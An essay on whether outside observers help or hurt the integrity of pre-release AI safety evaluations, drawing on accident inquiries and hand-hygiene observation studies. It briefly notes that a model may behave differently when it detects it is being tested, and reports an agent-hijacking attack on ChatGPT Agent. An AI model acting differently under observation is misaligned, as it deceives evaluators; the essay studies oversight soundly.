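# Outside observers and the integrity of safety tests before AI models are released

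## Who watches a pre-deployment evaluation, and what counts as following procedure?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards before the developer releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. Developers of the most capable models run these tests to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards against such misuse work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, the developer's own staff usually assess what the model can do first and then assess the safeguards. Outsiders may help with either task. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

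One reason to involve outsiders is that they might counteract pressure to launch a product on time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off too early so that a launch can go ahead on schedule. But people with an audience sometimes rush, improvise or put off stopping. Do outside observers make a developer follow its agreed test procedure more closely, or less?

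### One evaluation in five stages

An approved procedure is the set of written steps, limits and sign-offs that an organisation agrees to before a test begins. For example, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems. It has 100 practice tasks, each with a short string of text (a "flag") hidden in a target machine, and the model succeeds if it finds the string.

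Staff first write a plan that sets out what the test measures, which tasks count, how many attempts the model gets and what score would worry them. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests models before release, does most of this before it has the model. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that staff write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. It compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of committing to a method before collecting data. Staff plan early because, when a launch is imminent, there is little time to check the quality of a test that someone is still designing.

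Even this plan leaves the final prompts and settings open, because staff can only find good ones by experimenting with the model. Evaluators call the experimenting capability elicitation. It needs a fence around it, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, contains one. Evaluators should split their tasks into a handful for first exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning the prompts, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final scored run. In the invented case that could mean 4, 72 and 24 tasks. An evaluator who tunes on the scored tasks will tend to overestimate the model. (The network wrote mainly for simpler question-and-answer tests, but considers many of its practices applicable to tests like this one, in which a model acts on a computer over many steps.)

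Staff then prepare the test environment, usually a sandbox of isolated machines that keeps the model from acting on any other system. The procedure specifies which version of the model to test, whether its safeguards are on, and whether it has internet access. Internet access affects the score as well as security, because a model that can search the web may look up the answers. This step is a natural place for a hold point, where work stops until a named person consents. For example, the developer's head of security might have to confirm that the sandbox has no connection to outside systems before anyone starts the run.

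During the scored run, following procedure mostly means not interfering. The model gets five attempts at each of the 24 tasks under the same settings, and the software logs every input and output. A tag on each log shows whether it comes from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. If a machine crashes or a script has a bug, the International Network wants evaluators to document the fault, decide whether it warrants re-running the affected part, and record the fix. A good procedure also gives someone stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test at once without first having to justify the decision, which would be hardest to do in front of observers.

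Scoring comes fourth. Finding a flag is easy to score. Another language model often grades written answers, and staff compare a sample of its grades with human judgement. Even with flags, the choice of scoring rule can change the result a lot. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a given task on each independent attempt. Its average success rate is then 20 per cent. If the rule instead counts a task as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the chance of a solve is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Either rule is defensible, because the average describes typical performance and the five-attempt rule comes closer to what a persistent attacker could get. But the plan has to name the rule, because it is not defensible to choose one after seeing the results.

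In the last step, someone with authority compares the score with the threshold in the plan and then releases the model, holds it back or orders better safeguards. The procedure specifies who decides, what they must have read and what the published account contains. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets a sensible standard for that account, which should include enough for others to judge the quality and limits of the evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. Outside evaluators inform the decision but don't make it. The AI Security Institute itself considers the science too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

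Real procedures are often looser than this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, the American standards agency NIST concedes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Brundage and colleagues find that the criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit. Such gaps make it harder for outsiders to catch misconduct. If a plan doesn't specify the number of attempts, an evaluator can add one without departing from the plan, and an outsider who watches the whole run will see nothing wrong.

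### When a change is a shortcut

Now suppose a bank is considering buying access to the model, and its technology chief comes to watch the scored run. The model fails all five attempts at task 17. Because the task resembles the bank's own systems, the technology chief asks whether the engineer could let the model try again. The engineer agrees, the sixth attempt succeeds, and task 17 goes into the results as solved.

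That is a shortcut, meaning a departure from the approved procedure that saves time, effort or embarrassment and that nobody authorised in advance. It spared the engineer the embarrassment of refusing a guest. On the earlier assumption, the extra attempt had a one in five chance of turning a failure into a success. No other task got an extra attempt, so the total now mixes two scoring rules.

The engineer could have paused and asked the person who approved the plan. If she had agreed before the sixth attempt, recorded who asked for it and why, and reported the extra run separately from the main score, the developer would have made an authorised change. It would have been simpler to finish the scored run and then repeat task 17 for the guest, tagged to keep it out of the results. The model does the same thing in each version, but the versions differ in whether someone with authority agreed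 beforehand and whether a reader of the final report can tell what happened.

Whether a retry follows procedure also depends on the stage. Staff are expected to retry the 72 practice tasks while tuning prompts, but retrying any of the 24 scored tasks spoils the measurement.

Outsiders can also prompt legitimate changes. To estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI's staff deliberately trained it to have dangerous abilities before its release. OpenAI says outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results and then made recommendations. It says it changed the final process in response, and it recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, so readers can trace the changes.

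The integrity of an evaluation is the degree to which staff followed the approved plan in running, scoring and reporting it, and recorded and justified any departures. A test with ten documented changes can therefore have more integrity than a test with one concealed change. Integrity does not guarantee accuracy, because staff can follow a poor plan exactly and still learn little about the model.

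The bank's request also turned a check of whether something works into a demonstration to an audience that it does. A failure during a demonstration is awkward, and the natural response is to try again rather than treat the failure as a result, as one would in a check. Demonstrations are fine in themselves, but a check that turns into one is a problem if its score still counts. Acceptance tests, which decide whether a buyer or owner takes delivery of a product, seem especially prone to this because the audience has a stake in the outcome and both sides want to finish. In 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan on a flight before its return to its owner, with the owner's staff on board.

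### The kinds of outsider

The bank's technology chief is an observer, someone from outside the testing organisation who watches a test but isn't responsible for running it. An external evaluator is an outside body that runs its own tests on a developer's model or reviews the developer's tests. The difference matters because an external evaluator may cut its own procedure short for its own reasons, while an observer can only affect a procedure that someone else runs.

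Outsiders also differ in their motives, their knowledge and their leverage, roughly as follows.

| Outsider | What they want | Departures they can recognise | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | A product that suits their own use, soon | Failures on tasks like their own; seldom a breach of the test plan | Can refuse to buy |
| Commercial partner, such as a cloud company | A launch on the agreed date without a scandal | Changes to the parts they host or build | Contract terms, sometimes a say in timing |
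| Regulator | Compliance with the law | Breaches of written duties, if they obtain the records | Whatever the law grants: demands for documents, fines, bans |
| Government institute | Early knowledge of risks to the public and to national security | Technical faults in models, safeguards and test methods | Advice to government; seldom legal force |
| Paid evaluator | A sound finding and the next contract | Technical faults within the contracted scope | Reputation; can resign |
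| Unpaid evaluator | A sound finding and continued access | Technical faults within the access on offer | Publicity; can leave without losing a fee |
| Embedded evaluator | Evidence of how the developer works day to day | Breaches of the plan itself, if they see logs and can question staff | Publication, within agreed terms |

To recognise a shortcut, an outsider needs the approved plan and a record of what staff did, but most evaluators of AI models get neither. Brundage and colleagues sort access into levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model inputs and read its outputs, grey-box access adds a partial view of its workings, and white-box access gives full access to the model. They put logs, documentation and organisational records in a separate category, "outside-the-box". In January 2026 they found that black-box access was still the norm and that developers rarely shared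 internal records.

An evaluator in that position can do valuable work without learning anything about procedure. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. These findings didn't show whether OpenAI's staff had followed their own test plan. Evaluators can't always vouch for their own tests either. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an outside evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, and that evaluators have limited means of noticing.

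An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with some of the access that employees have, is better placed. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in 2026 to host embedded evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it will share source code, evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, among other things, as each assessment requires.

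Outside observers more often have knowledge than power. OpenAI describes its agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can usually shape its timing and scope. Paid and unpaid evaluators differ less than the table might suggest. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment contingent on the results, and says that some decline it. Those who decline still need access to the next model and money from another source. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the philanthropy that has filled this funding gap as unpredictable and insufficient.

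### Deterrent, cause or both

A model may behave differently when it detects cues that it is being tested, in which case its results are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. People changing their behaviour because someone is watching them is a separate problem that needs different remedies.

Outside observers could plausibly make staff either more or less likely to follow procedure. An engineer has a reason not to skip a step if a competent outsider will read the logs, but also a reason not to call a halt if a customer is waiting. Both effects could occur in the same evaluation. A visit from a government institute might lead staff to write a more careful plan and later make them reluctant to stop a faulty run while the visitors watch. Anyone who judged the evaluation as a whole might conclude that the visitors had made no difference.

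Outsiders also tend to arrive when time is shortest. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days to test it. The AI Security Institute estimates that its lightest, fully automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its deepest take several weeks. If someone departs from procedure while an outsider is present, the cause may therefore be the launch date rather than the outsider. To tell which, researchers would need either to compare similar tests with and without outsiders, or to have the kind of record accident investigators try to assemble, detailed enough to show why a particular person departed from the plan at a particular moment.

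## What did accident inquiries find when customers or guests were present?

Accident investigators reconstruct events minute by minute from recorders and testimony, which people rarely do for an ordinary test with visitors in the room. Two of their inquiries are detailed enough to show who said what, and in what order. In one, an airline had come to take back an airliner it had leased out. In the other, the US Navy was hosting guests on a submarine. Each time, someone exceeded a written limit with outsiders a few feet away. It is harder to tell whether the outsiders were the reason than some retellings suggest.

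### The A320 off Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 (registration D-AXLA) crashed into the Mediterranean off Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. XL Airways Germany, a charter airline, had leased the aircraft from Air New Zealand in 2006 and was about to return it. The flight was an acceptance test, required by the lease to check the aircraft's systems before the return. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, two XL Airways pilots were at the controls and an Air New Zealand pilot was in the observer's seat. Three Air New Zealand engineers and an engineer from New Zealand's aviation authority were also aboard.

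Airbus had published no procedure for airlines to follow on a flight like this, so Air New Zealand had put together a programme from the manual that Airbus's own crews use when they deliver a new aircraft. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, those delivery flights also carry a customer's pilot. But at least one of the crew must be a qualified test pilot, and an Airbus test engineer must brief the pilots on each check, tell them what to expect and record the results. The Perpignan flight had a customer's pilot aboard but no test pilot or test engineer.

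The Air New Zealand pilot read out the checks, which was roughly the test engineer's job. Investigators found that he had never done this type of flight and had prepared with two simulator sessions on his own, according to extracts from the final report in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016). The captain had taken part in one Airbus acceptance flight, in 2004, but neither he nor his copilot had any training for check flights. AIN's *French Accident Investigators Find Hole in EU Regs* (2009) reported that the BEA found no document that set limits for such flights or listed the skills they required.

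The check that went wrong tested a safeguard against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, which tends to happen when an aircraft flies slowly with its nose high. Small vanes on the fuselage measure this angle. If it grows too large, the A320's computers apply full engine power and stop the pilot from raising the nose further. To test this, the pilot deliberately slows the aircraft, pulls back on the stick and waits for the computers to respond. The pilots are supposed to know beforehand the speeds at which this should happen for the aircraft's weight, so that they can stop the test if the aircraft slows below those speeds and nothing happens.

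The safeguard could not work on this aircraft because workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage three days earlier without covering the sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude, locking both vanes at nearly the same angle. The computers therefore detected no disagreement between them, and the crew didn't notice the problem either.

The flight took off at 15:44 local time, more than two hours late. A few minutes later the captain asked a regional air traffic controller for permission to fly a full circle. The controller had just phoned a colleague about what he called a "disguised test flight", because he doubted that the operator had made the proper request. The controller refused, on the grounds that such a flight could not take place among general traffic. The captain had asked Perpignan's controllers that morning whether he needed special airspace.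 They had told him he didn't, since an XL Airways crew in a Boeing 737 had just followed an identical flight plan without trouble.

After the controller's refusal, the crew shortened the flight and, in the investigators' words, had to "adapt and improvise in order to be able to complete their task". The controller was an outsider who enforced a rule, but he had authority only over the airspace, so he could turn down a manoeuvre but couldn't make the crew return and replan the flight. That would have been the sensible response to finding that the plan didn't fit the airspace.

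The first departures from the test programme were small. It called for a check of the flight controls in a backup mode during the descent, above 14,000 feet. The captain decided to do it at 13,000, the Air New Zealand pilot accepted this, and the crew eventually did it at about 12,000 without incident.

Earlier, at cruising altitude, the Air New Zealand pilot had told the crew that the stall safeguard should be checked at 14,000 feet, not on the approach to landing. When he described the check again at about 16:38, he mentioned neither the altitude nor the limit speeds. By then the aircraft was below 14,000 feet and a controller was directing it towards the runway at Perpignan, where the crew planned to break off the landing and fly on to Frankfurt.

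About three minutes later, the captain seemed to have given up on doing the slow flight test then. FlightGlobal's *Crashed A320 attempted slow flight test at low altitude* quotes him as telling the Air New Zealand pilot that "we will have to do the slow flight probably later". He said he might do it on the way to Frankfurt or skip it.

The aircraft then came out below the clouds. At 16:43:37 the captain switched off the autopilot and asked, "Down below the clouds so you want what?" The Air New Zealand pilot asked, "to go slower you mean", and both XL Airways pilots said yes. When the captain asked him for the speeds, he replied that they should slow down until the automatic thrust came in. Nobody read out the speeds listed in the programme.

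| Local time | Altitude | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:43:41 | 4,080 ft | 166 knots | Captain pulls the engines back to idle |
| 16:44:30 | 3,000 ft | 136 knots | Aircraft levels off, set up for landing |
| 16:44:44 | 2,980 ft | 123.5 knots | Lowest speed a pilot would normally select |
| 16:44:58 | 2,940 ft | 107 knots | Lowest speed the safeguard should allow |
| 16:45:05 | 2,910 ft | 99 knots | Stall warning sounds |
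| 16:46:07 | 340 ft | 263 knots | Recording ends |

Accounts of the crash give different altitudes because they refer to different moments. The captain began the check just above 4,000 feet, continued it at 3,000 and got the stall warning slightly below that. Accounts also differ on the altitude he should have used. Airbus's manual gives 14,000 feet for the check and 10,000 as the minimum, while Air New Zealand described its own rule as between 10,000 and 14,000, according to RNZ's *Air NZ 'still unclear' why fatal manoeuvre performed* (2010). The programme written for the lease did not copy Airbus's altitude range exactly. The crew began the check almost 6,000 feet below Airbus's minimum.

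The altitude left the crew little room to recover, but a stopping rule might still have saved them. The safeguard should have kept the aircraft from slowing below 107 knots, and the stall warning came seven seconds after it passed that speed, at 99 knots. If the crew had agreed to abandon the check at 107, they would have had an obvious cue, but they waited for the computers to act. The captain responded to the warning by applying full power and pushing the nose down, as pilots learn to do, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface fully to its nose-up position. He lost control, and the recording stopped about a minute later.

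*Hands across the sea*, by BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011), describes the crew as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the safeguard. The final report likewise attributes the crash to an "improvised demonstration". According to that report, a crew doing a check has to anticipate that the system will fail and decide in advance how to stop. If the pilots think they are only showing that the system works, deciding how to stop seems like a formality.

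The investigators didn't write that anyone was showing off for the customer, though "demonstrating" could be read that way. Their list of contributing factors includes the low altitude, the workload, the borrowed programme, the missing regulations and the careless rinsing. They came closest to citing the customer's presence when they named poor coordination in an "atypical team" of three airline pilots as a probable factor. The three had never worked together, and two of them sometimes spoke German in front of the third, who didn't understand it. The same criticism would apply if the third pilot had come from XL Airways.

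Other accounts were less careful. An article in Crikey, an Australian news site, said the BEA had found that a New Zealand pilot persuaded a reluctant German captain. David Learmount, an aviation safety specialist at FlightGlobal, told Radio New Zealand that the New Zealanders had pushed for the tests out of frustration. In the Otago Daily Times' *Air NZ hit out at specialist's interpretation of pre-crash events*, Air New Zealand calls his claims "speculative and baseless" and says its pilot was there only to observe and the German captain began the check on his own initiative. RNZ's *Air NZ rejects crash claim* reports, however, that according to the interim report, the New Zealand pilot had repeated a request for the manoeuvre three minutes before the crash.

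Neither side's version fits the recording well. The exchange some two and a half minutes before the crash was an answer to the captain's question, and it is a stretch to call "to go slower you mean" a request. But Air New Zealand's version also leaves out too much. The investigators found that its pilot took an active part in the programme, and the captain started the check only after asking him what he wanted. (Even who was in the cockpit is in dispute. The airline says that its pilot was the only member of its staff there, while the Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a database of accidents, also puts one of the engineers there.)

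The captain may have been deferring to a customer when he asked "So you want what?" But a few minutes earlier, before the backup-mode check, he had used almost the same words, "you want alternate law", just to confirm the next item with the man who had the list. The evidence for Learmount's theory of frustration is also mixed. The refusal did disrupt the flight, but the investigators thought the crew had carried out several of the earlier checks "in a relaxed and professional manner".

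The owner's demand for the check contributed more clearly to the accident than the presence of its pilot in the cockpit. Without the lease there would have been no flight, and Air New Zealand's programme gave airline pilots a task meant for test crews. Those causes would have remained if its pilot had waited on the ground for a signed form. His presence may even have helped at times, since he said that the check belonged at 14,000 feet. But he didn't object when the captain began it at 4,000. He couldn't have made the captain stop, but a clear objection from the owner's representative would have been hard to ignore.

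### USS Greeneville

On 9 February 2001, the American attack submarine USS Greeneville surfaced at speed and struck the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing and training ship, from below about nine miles south of Oahu, Hawaii. The ship sank within five minutes, and nine of the 35 people aboard died. The submarine was carrying 106 crew, 16 civilian guests and the chief of staff to the commander of the Pacific submarine force. Most of what follows comes from the *Marine Accident Brief* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It draws on the board's own interviews, testimony to a Navy court of inquiry and data recorded by the submarine.

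The Navy took civilians to sea to promote its work, and this trip took place only for their benefit. The captain had asked to delay a planned test voyage and take the guests out separately. His superiors had agreed, although a Navy instruction said that ships should not get under way solely to accommodate guests. The outing was therefore a demonstration, but it still had an approved procedure, because the captain's standing orders set out how the crew should bring the submarine up safely.

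Much of that procedure exists because a submarine crew listening with sonar can find another ship's direction but not its distance. To estimate the distance, the crew hold a steady course for a few minutes, then another, and watch how the direction changes. As the submarine moves, the direction changes a lot if the ship is nearby and hardly at all if it is distant. The crew need at least two of these steady stretches, called legs, and the captain's orders required him to hold each one for at least three minutes. The method doesn't work while the submarine is turning or changing speed.

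The crew were behind schedule by lunchtime. The wardroom was too small for all the guests, so they ate in two sittings, and the first ran over because the captain was talking with them. The second ended at about 12:45, a quarter of an hour after the day's manoeuvres should have begun. The captain then stayed in his cabin signing photographs for the guests. The submarine was due back at a point outside Pearl Harbor at 14:00, and shortly before 13:00 several officers realised it would be late. The navigator judged that they could still arrive on time if they surfaced at once and headed in, but he knew the captain wanted to do the manoeuvres. When the captain's second in command reminded him of the time, the captain said, "Well, I guess we are going to be late."

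The guests gathered in the control room at about 13:10. Counting crew, 33 people were in the control room and the small sonar room next to it. Six or eight guests stood between the technician tracking nearby ships and the large paper plot where he was supposed to record their positions. Others partly blocked the screens normally used by the officer of the deck, who was in charge of steering the submarine. The control room's repeater screen for the sonar display had been broken since before the submarine sailed. In the sonar room, a trainee tried to answer questions while watching his display, until an off-duty colleague asked the guests to leave.

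From 13:15 the captain took the submarine through steep dives and climbs and then fast turns, while giving the guests a commentary. The technician stopped keeping the plot and told no one. Since no one mentioned it, he assumed no one had noticed. He did not change his estimate of the Ehime Maru's position for 23 minutes.

The captain then wanted to come up to periscope depth, look around, and finish with an emergency surfacing, in which the crew force air into the ballast tanks and the submarine rises rapidly. At 13:31 he gave the officer of the deck five minutes to reach periscope depth.

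| Step before surfacing | What the orders required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a steady course | At least 3 minutes on each leg | 91 seconds on one course, about 90 on the next |
| Prepare for periscope depth | At least 8 minutes | Captain allowed 5 minutes to be at that depth |
| Brief key staff on nearby ships | Officer of the deck holds a briefing | He held none |
| Keep the paper plot | Technician may stop only with permission | He stopped without asking |
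| Report any ship within 4,000 yards | Technician tells the control room | He didn't report the Ehime Maru |

The short legs probably did the most harm. On the first leg, the submarine kept a steady speed and depth for only about 20 of the 91 seconds. In the safety board's analysis, full legs would have shown the direction from the submarine to the Ehime Maru changing by about 50 degrees, compared with about 10 on the legs the captain ran. With a change of 50 degrees, it would have been very hard to mistake the Ehime Maru for a distant ship.

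The officer of the deck dropped the briefing to try to meet the captain's target, but he missed it anyway. The submarine reached periscope depth about seven and a half minutes after the order. At 13:37:48 the technician, also rushing, changed his estimate of the distance to the Ehime Maru from 16,000 yards to 4,000. The ship was actually about 2,500 yards away. He later said he had failed to notice the 4,000-yard figure because he was trying to get everything done.

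When the periscope broke the surface, the officer of the deck made three quick sweeps and announced that no ships were close by. The captain then took the periscope, searched briefly and saw nothing either. He ordered a dive and then invited three guests to take part in the emergency surfacing. One sat at the helm, another worked the levers that released the air and the third was at the diving alarm, each supervised by experienced crew. The submarine hit the Ehime Maru on the way up.

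Several people kept information or doubts to themselves. The second in command had seen three ships on the sonar display and told neither the captain nor the officer of the deck. The officer of the deck thought the five-minute order was unusual. He told investigators that he would normally never skip the briefing, but that the captain, the second in command, other department heads and the admiral's chief of staff were all there. He assumed that the captain, who had far more experience, understood the situation. When nobody saw a ship through the periscope, the technician became more confident in estimates that he had good reason to doubt.

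Unlike the pilots at Perpignan, the captain survived and could explain his decisions. He said his officer of the deck was slow, and that he had given him a five-minute goal without expecting him to meet it. He also testified that he had chosen not to follow parts of his standing orders because he judged them unnecessary at the time. He arguably had the authority to change the eight-minute minimum, because it was in his own orders and the Navy let captains adapt those. But the three-minute rule came from a Navy publication. And when a captain waives a rule during a manoeuvre without telling his crew, they have no chance to ask what should replace it.

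The safety board blamed the collision on poor communication between the captain and his senior team, which led to inadequate analysis of nearby ships, and on the captain's decision to surface as he did. It counted his failure to manage the guests as a contributing factor but did not conclude that they had directly caused the collision. The Navy's court of inquiry found that the guests' presence had indirect effects. The captain denied that their presence had played a part.

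His denial is hard to reconcile with his own statement that the guests had blocked his view of the plot. The blocked plot is the best-documented effect of their presence. The technician gave the crowding as one of his reasons for abandoning it, and Navy officials who later examined it found essentially no entries for nearby ships in the hour before the collision. A complete plot might not have prevented the collision, since the technician already had a better estimate on his screen less than a minute before the submarine reached periscope depth and didn't act on it.

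Hosting the guests put the submarine behind schedule, but the captain had already accepted that he would be late, so it seems unlikely that he would have dropped safety steps to save three minutes. He might have been impatient to please the guests, impatient with a slow officer, or both. The officer of the deck thought he seemed frustrated when the manoeuvres couldn't start right away, but the evidence doesn't establish his motive.

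The crew's silence is even harder to attribute to the civilians. The officer of the deck gave the presence of certain people as his reason for skipping the briefing, but they were all his superiors in the Navy, and most of them would have been aboard on any voyage. Crews also defer to experienced captains when no guests are aboard. It may be more awkward to question a captain while he explains the manoeuvre to his guests, and that seems plausible to me as a description of most workplaces, but the officer didn't say it.

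### Two more crashes

A third inquiry did connect a visitor to the crash. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet 100, a new Russian airliner, flew into Mount Salak in Indonesia on a demonstration flight for prospective buyers, killing all 45 people aboard. Indonesian investigators found that a long conversation unrelated to the flight had distracted the crew, so they missed a turn and left the area where they had meant to circle. The captain had been talking in the cockpit with a representative of a potential customer. When the terrain warning sounded, the crew took it for a fault in the system's database, and the captain switched it off.

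This case is stronger evidence than either of the longer ones, because the investigators named the distraction as a factor. But the problem was a fairly ordinary one, since a chatty colleague could have distracted the captain just as well. The investigators did not find that a wish to impress a buyer led him to fly lower or ignore the warning.

The crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse on 30 June 1994 can be explained without supposing that the crew were performing for their guests. Seven people died on the test flight, including two pilots from Alitalia, an airline customer. The crew were simulating an engine failure just after take-off, with the autopilot on. The autopilot was in a mode that did not limit how far it could raise the nose, the aircraft lost speed in a steep climb, and the captain took over too late to recover. Investigators also pointed to the high engine power, the weight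 loaded far towards the tail and the captain's tiring day.

It is also useful to imagine the other crashes without visitors. In the Superjet's cockpit, there would have been no conversation with them, and one of the factors that the inquiry named would have been absent. The Greeneville would not have sailed. If it had, the technician could have reached his plot, but the captain might still have cut the legs short. At Perpignan, if two XL Airways pilots had flown on their own under the same lease and programme, it is unclear whether they would have skipped the check or tried it at 4,000 feet.

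### What accidents cannot show

Even a complete account of these four crashes wouldn't show whether observers make tests more dangerous, because investigators don't study flights that end safely. Those include flights on which an owner's pilot objected to the altitude of a test and the captain agreed.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that airlines make 1,000 lease-return flights, 900 of them with the owner's pilot aboard, and that having that pilot aboard reduces the crash rate from one in 100 flights to one in 300. Three flights with an owner's pilot would then crash, and one without. Anyone reading the four accident reports might well conclude that owners' pilots are a hazard, although their presence had cut the risk by two thirds.

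The Perpignan inquiry describes two earlier flights of the kind that usually go unrecorded because they end safely. An XL Airways 737 that flew the same plan that morning asked for similar manoeuvres, got permission for them and landed. David and Sartorius note that the handover flight in May 2006, when XL Airways first took delivery of the A320, had already used a programme based on Air New Zealand's. Both flights are in the record only because of the later crash. It would be useful to know how closely their crews kept to the altitudes and limit speeds, and what any observers said to them.

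The gap can hide harm as well as benefit. The Greeneville's technician told investigators that he had served on many visitor cruises, on the Greeneville and other submarines, and had never kept the plot while civilians were in the control room. If he was right, crews were repeatedly skipping a required step in front of guests, and investigators learned of it only after a collision. His remark is in some ways better evidence than the collision, because it describes a pattern rather than a single event. But it is one man's recollection, and he had an obvious interest in making his omission sound normal.

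Even witnesses who survive can misremember what happened. The technician also said that he had changed his estimate of the Ehime Maru's distance to 9,000 yards just before the submarine surfaced, because the captain had seen nothing through the periscope. The recorded data indicate that he made the change after the collision. He may have been honestly mistaken, but his explanation of why he trusted the captain depends partly on his having made the change before the collision.

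Nobody survived the Perpignan crash, and investigators could not establish what the captain thought the man in the observer's seat expected of him, although they had his words, his control movements and the aircraft's speed to within a knot. After the interim report, Air New Zealand's chief executive, Rob Fyfe, complained in the Otago Daily Times' *Crash report 'not whole story'* that the published excerpts "only give you glimpses" of the flight. The final report filled in much of the sequence, but Fyfe still thought nobody would ever learn why the crew started the check at 4,000 feet.

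## Does being watched make people follow procedures more closely or less?

Unlike accident investigators, researchers can compare watched and unwatched crews wherever people repeat the same work every day and an outsider is present only some of the time. In hospitals and on fishing boats, people mostly followed the rules more closely, or at least kept more honest records, when an outsider was there. But those outsiders were auditors and inspectors whose job was to look for departures from the rules, not customers waiting for the work to finish. The results are therefore a better guide to a visit from a government institute than to one from the bank's technology chief in the invented case.

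### Hand cleaning on hospital wards

Hospital staff should clean their hands at set moments, such as before touching a patient, and a sensor in the dispenser can count each use whether or not anyone is watching. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used such sensors for eight months on two organ transplant wards. The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour because they know someone is observing them. The hospital's hygiene auditors wore electronic tags, so the researchers could work out which dispensers an auditor could see at any moment. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew what the study was about.

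| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour | Other explanation this comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| In an auditor's sight | 3.75 | |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 | Staff clean their hands more at some times of day |
| Same place, before the week of the audit | 1.07 | Some parts of a ward are busier than others |
| Same place, 1 to 5 minutes before the auditor came | 1.50 | Auditors go where staff are already busy |

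After auditors arrived, staff used the dispensers in the hallways, where an auditor could see them, two and a half times as often as they had a few minutes earlier. This suggests that the auditors hadn't just arrived at a busy time or place. Srigley and colleagues found no significant change inside patient rooms.

Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, in *Out of sight, out of mind*, counted 9.86 hand hygiene events an hour in the room nearest the auditor, compared with 3.98 when no auditor was present. The increase was smaller further away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left.

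Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found an even sharper drop. In a German intensive care unit, a trained student openly watched two rooms on ten mornings. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour while watched, compared with 2.6 in the same rooms on other days, and returned to their usual rate as soon as the sessions ended. The hospital had trained and reminded its staff for years, so they knew the rule. The student recorded hand cleaning at 70 per cent of the required moments. Rahe and colleagues reduce that figure by 24 per cent to estimate a true, unwatched rate of about 53 per cent. But the fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a reduction of one third, which would put the true rate nearer 47 per cent.

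A dispenser count can't show whether staff cleaned their hands at the right moments. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, avoided this problem at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, by training open and secret observers in the same way. The open observers were mostly nurses, and the secret ones were mostly medical students, who watched during their ordinary rounds and memorised short codes to write down later. The researchers then matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, time and place. Staff cleaned their hands 78 per cent of the time in front of an open observer and 55 per cent in front of a secret one. Some of that gap may come from differences between the observers, since the students worked from memory and earned 30 cents per observation, while the nurses were unpaid.

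The gap within that hospital was 30 percentage points for nurses but 11 for physicians. It was 11 points in intensive care and 41 in outpatient clinics, although the clinics supplied only 133 pairs. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a larger gap for an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where the electronic system recorded 40 per cent compliance with no human observer there, against 65 to 71 per cent with one. But the system ran around the clock, so the two figures may not cover the same hours.

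According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of being watched grows when there are many chances to observe, when people seldom comply to begin with, and when complying is easy. The observer's standing may also matter. In the German unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded compliance of 80 to 85 per cent over the years, compared with the student's 70 per cent. This is only weak evidence that staff behave better for an expert, because the measurements come from different periods and two observers may score the same behaviour differently.

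In an AI evaluation, the steps most like hand cleaning are quick and familiar ones, such as tagging a log file. Staff would probably do these more often with an outsider at the next desk. It would be a mistake to expect the same for a slow step that a visitor wouldn't notice anyone skipping, such as rerunning a batch of tasks overnight after a machine crash.

### Patients admitted during an inspection

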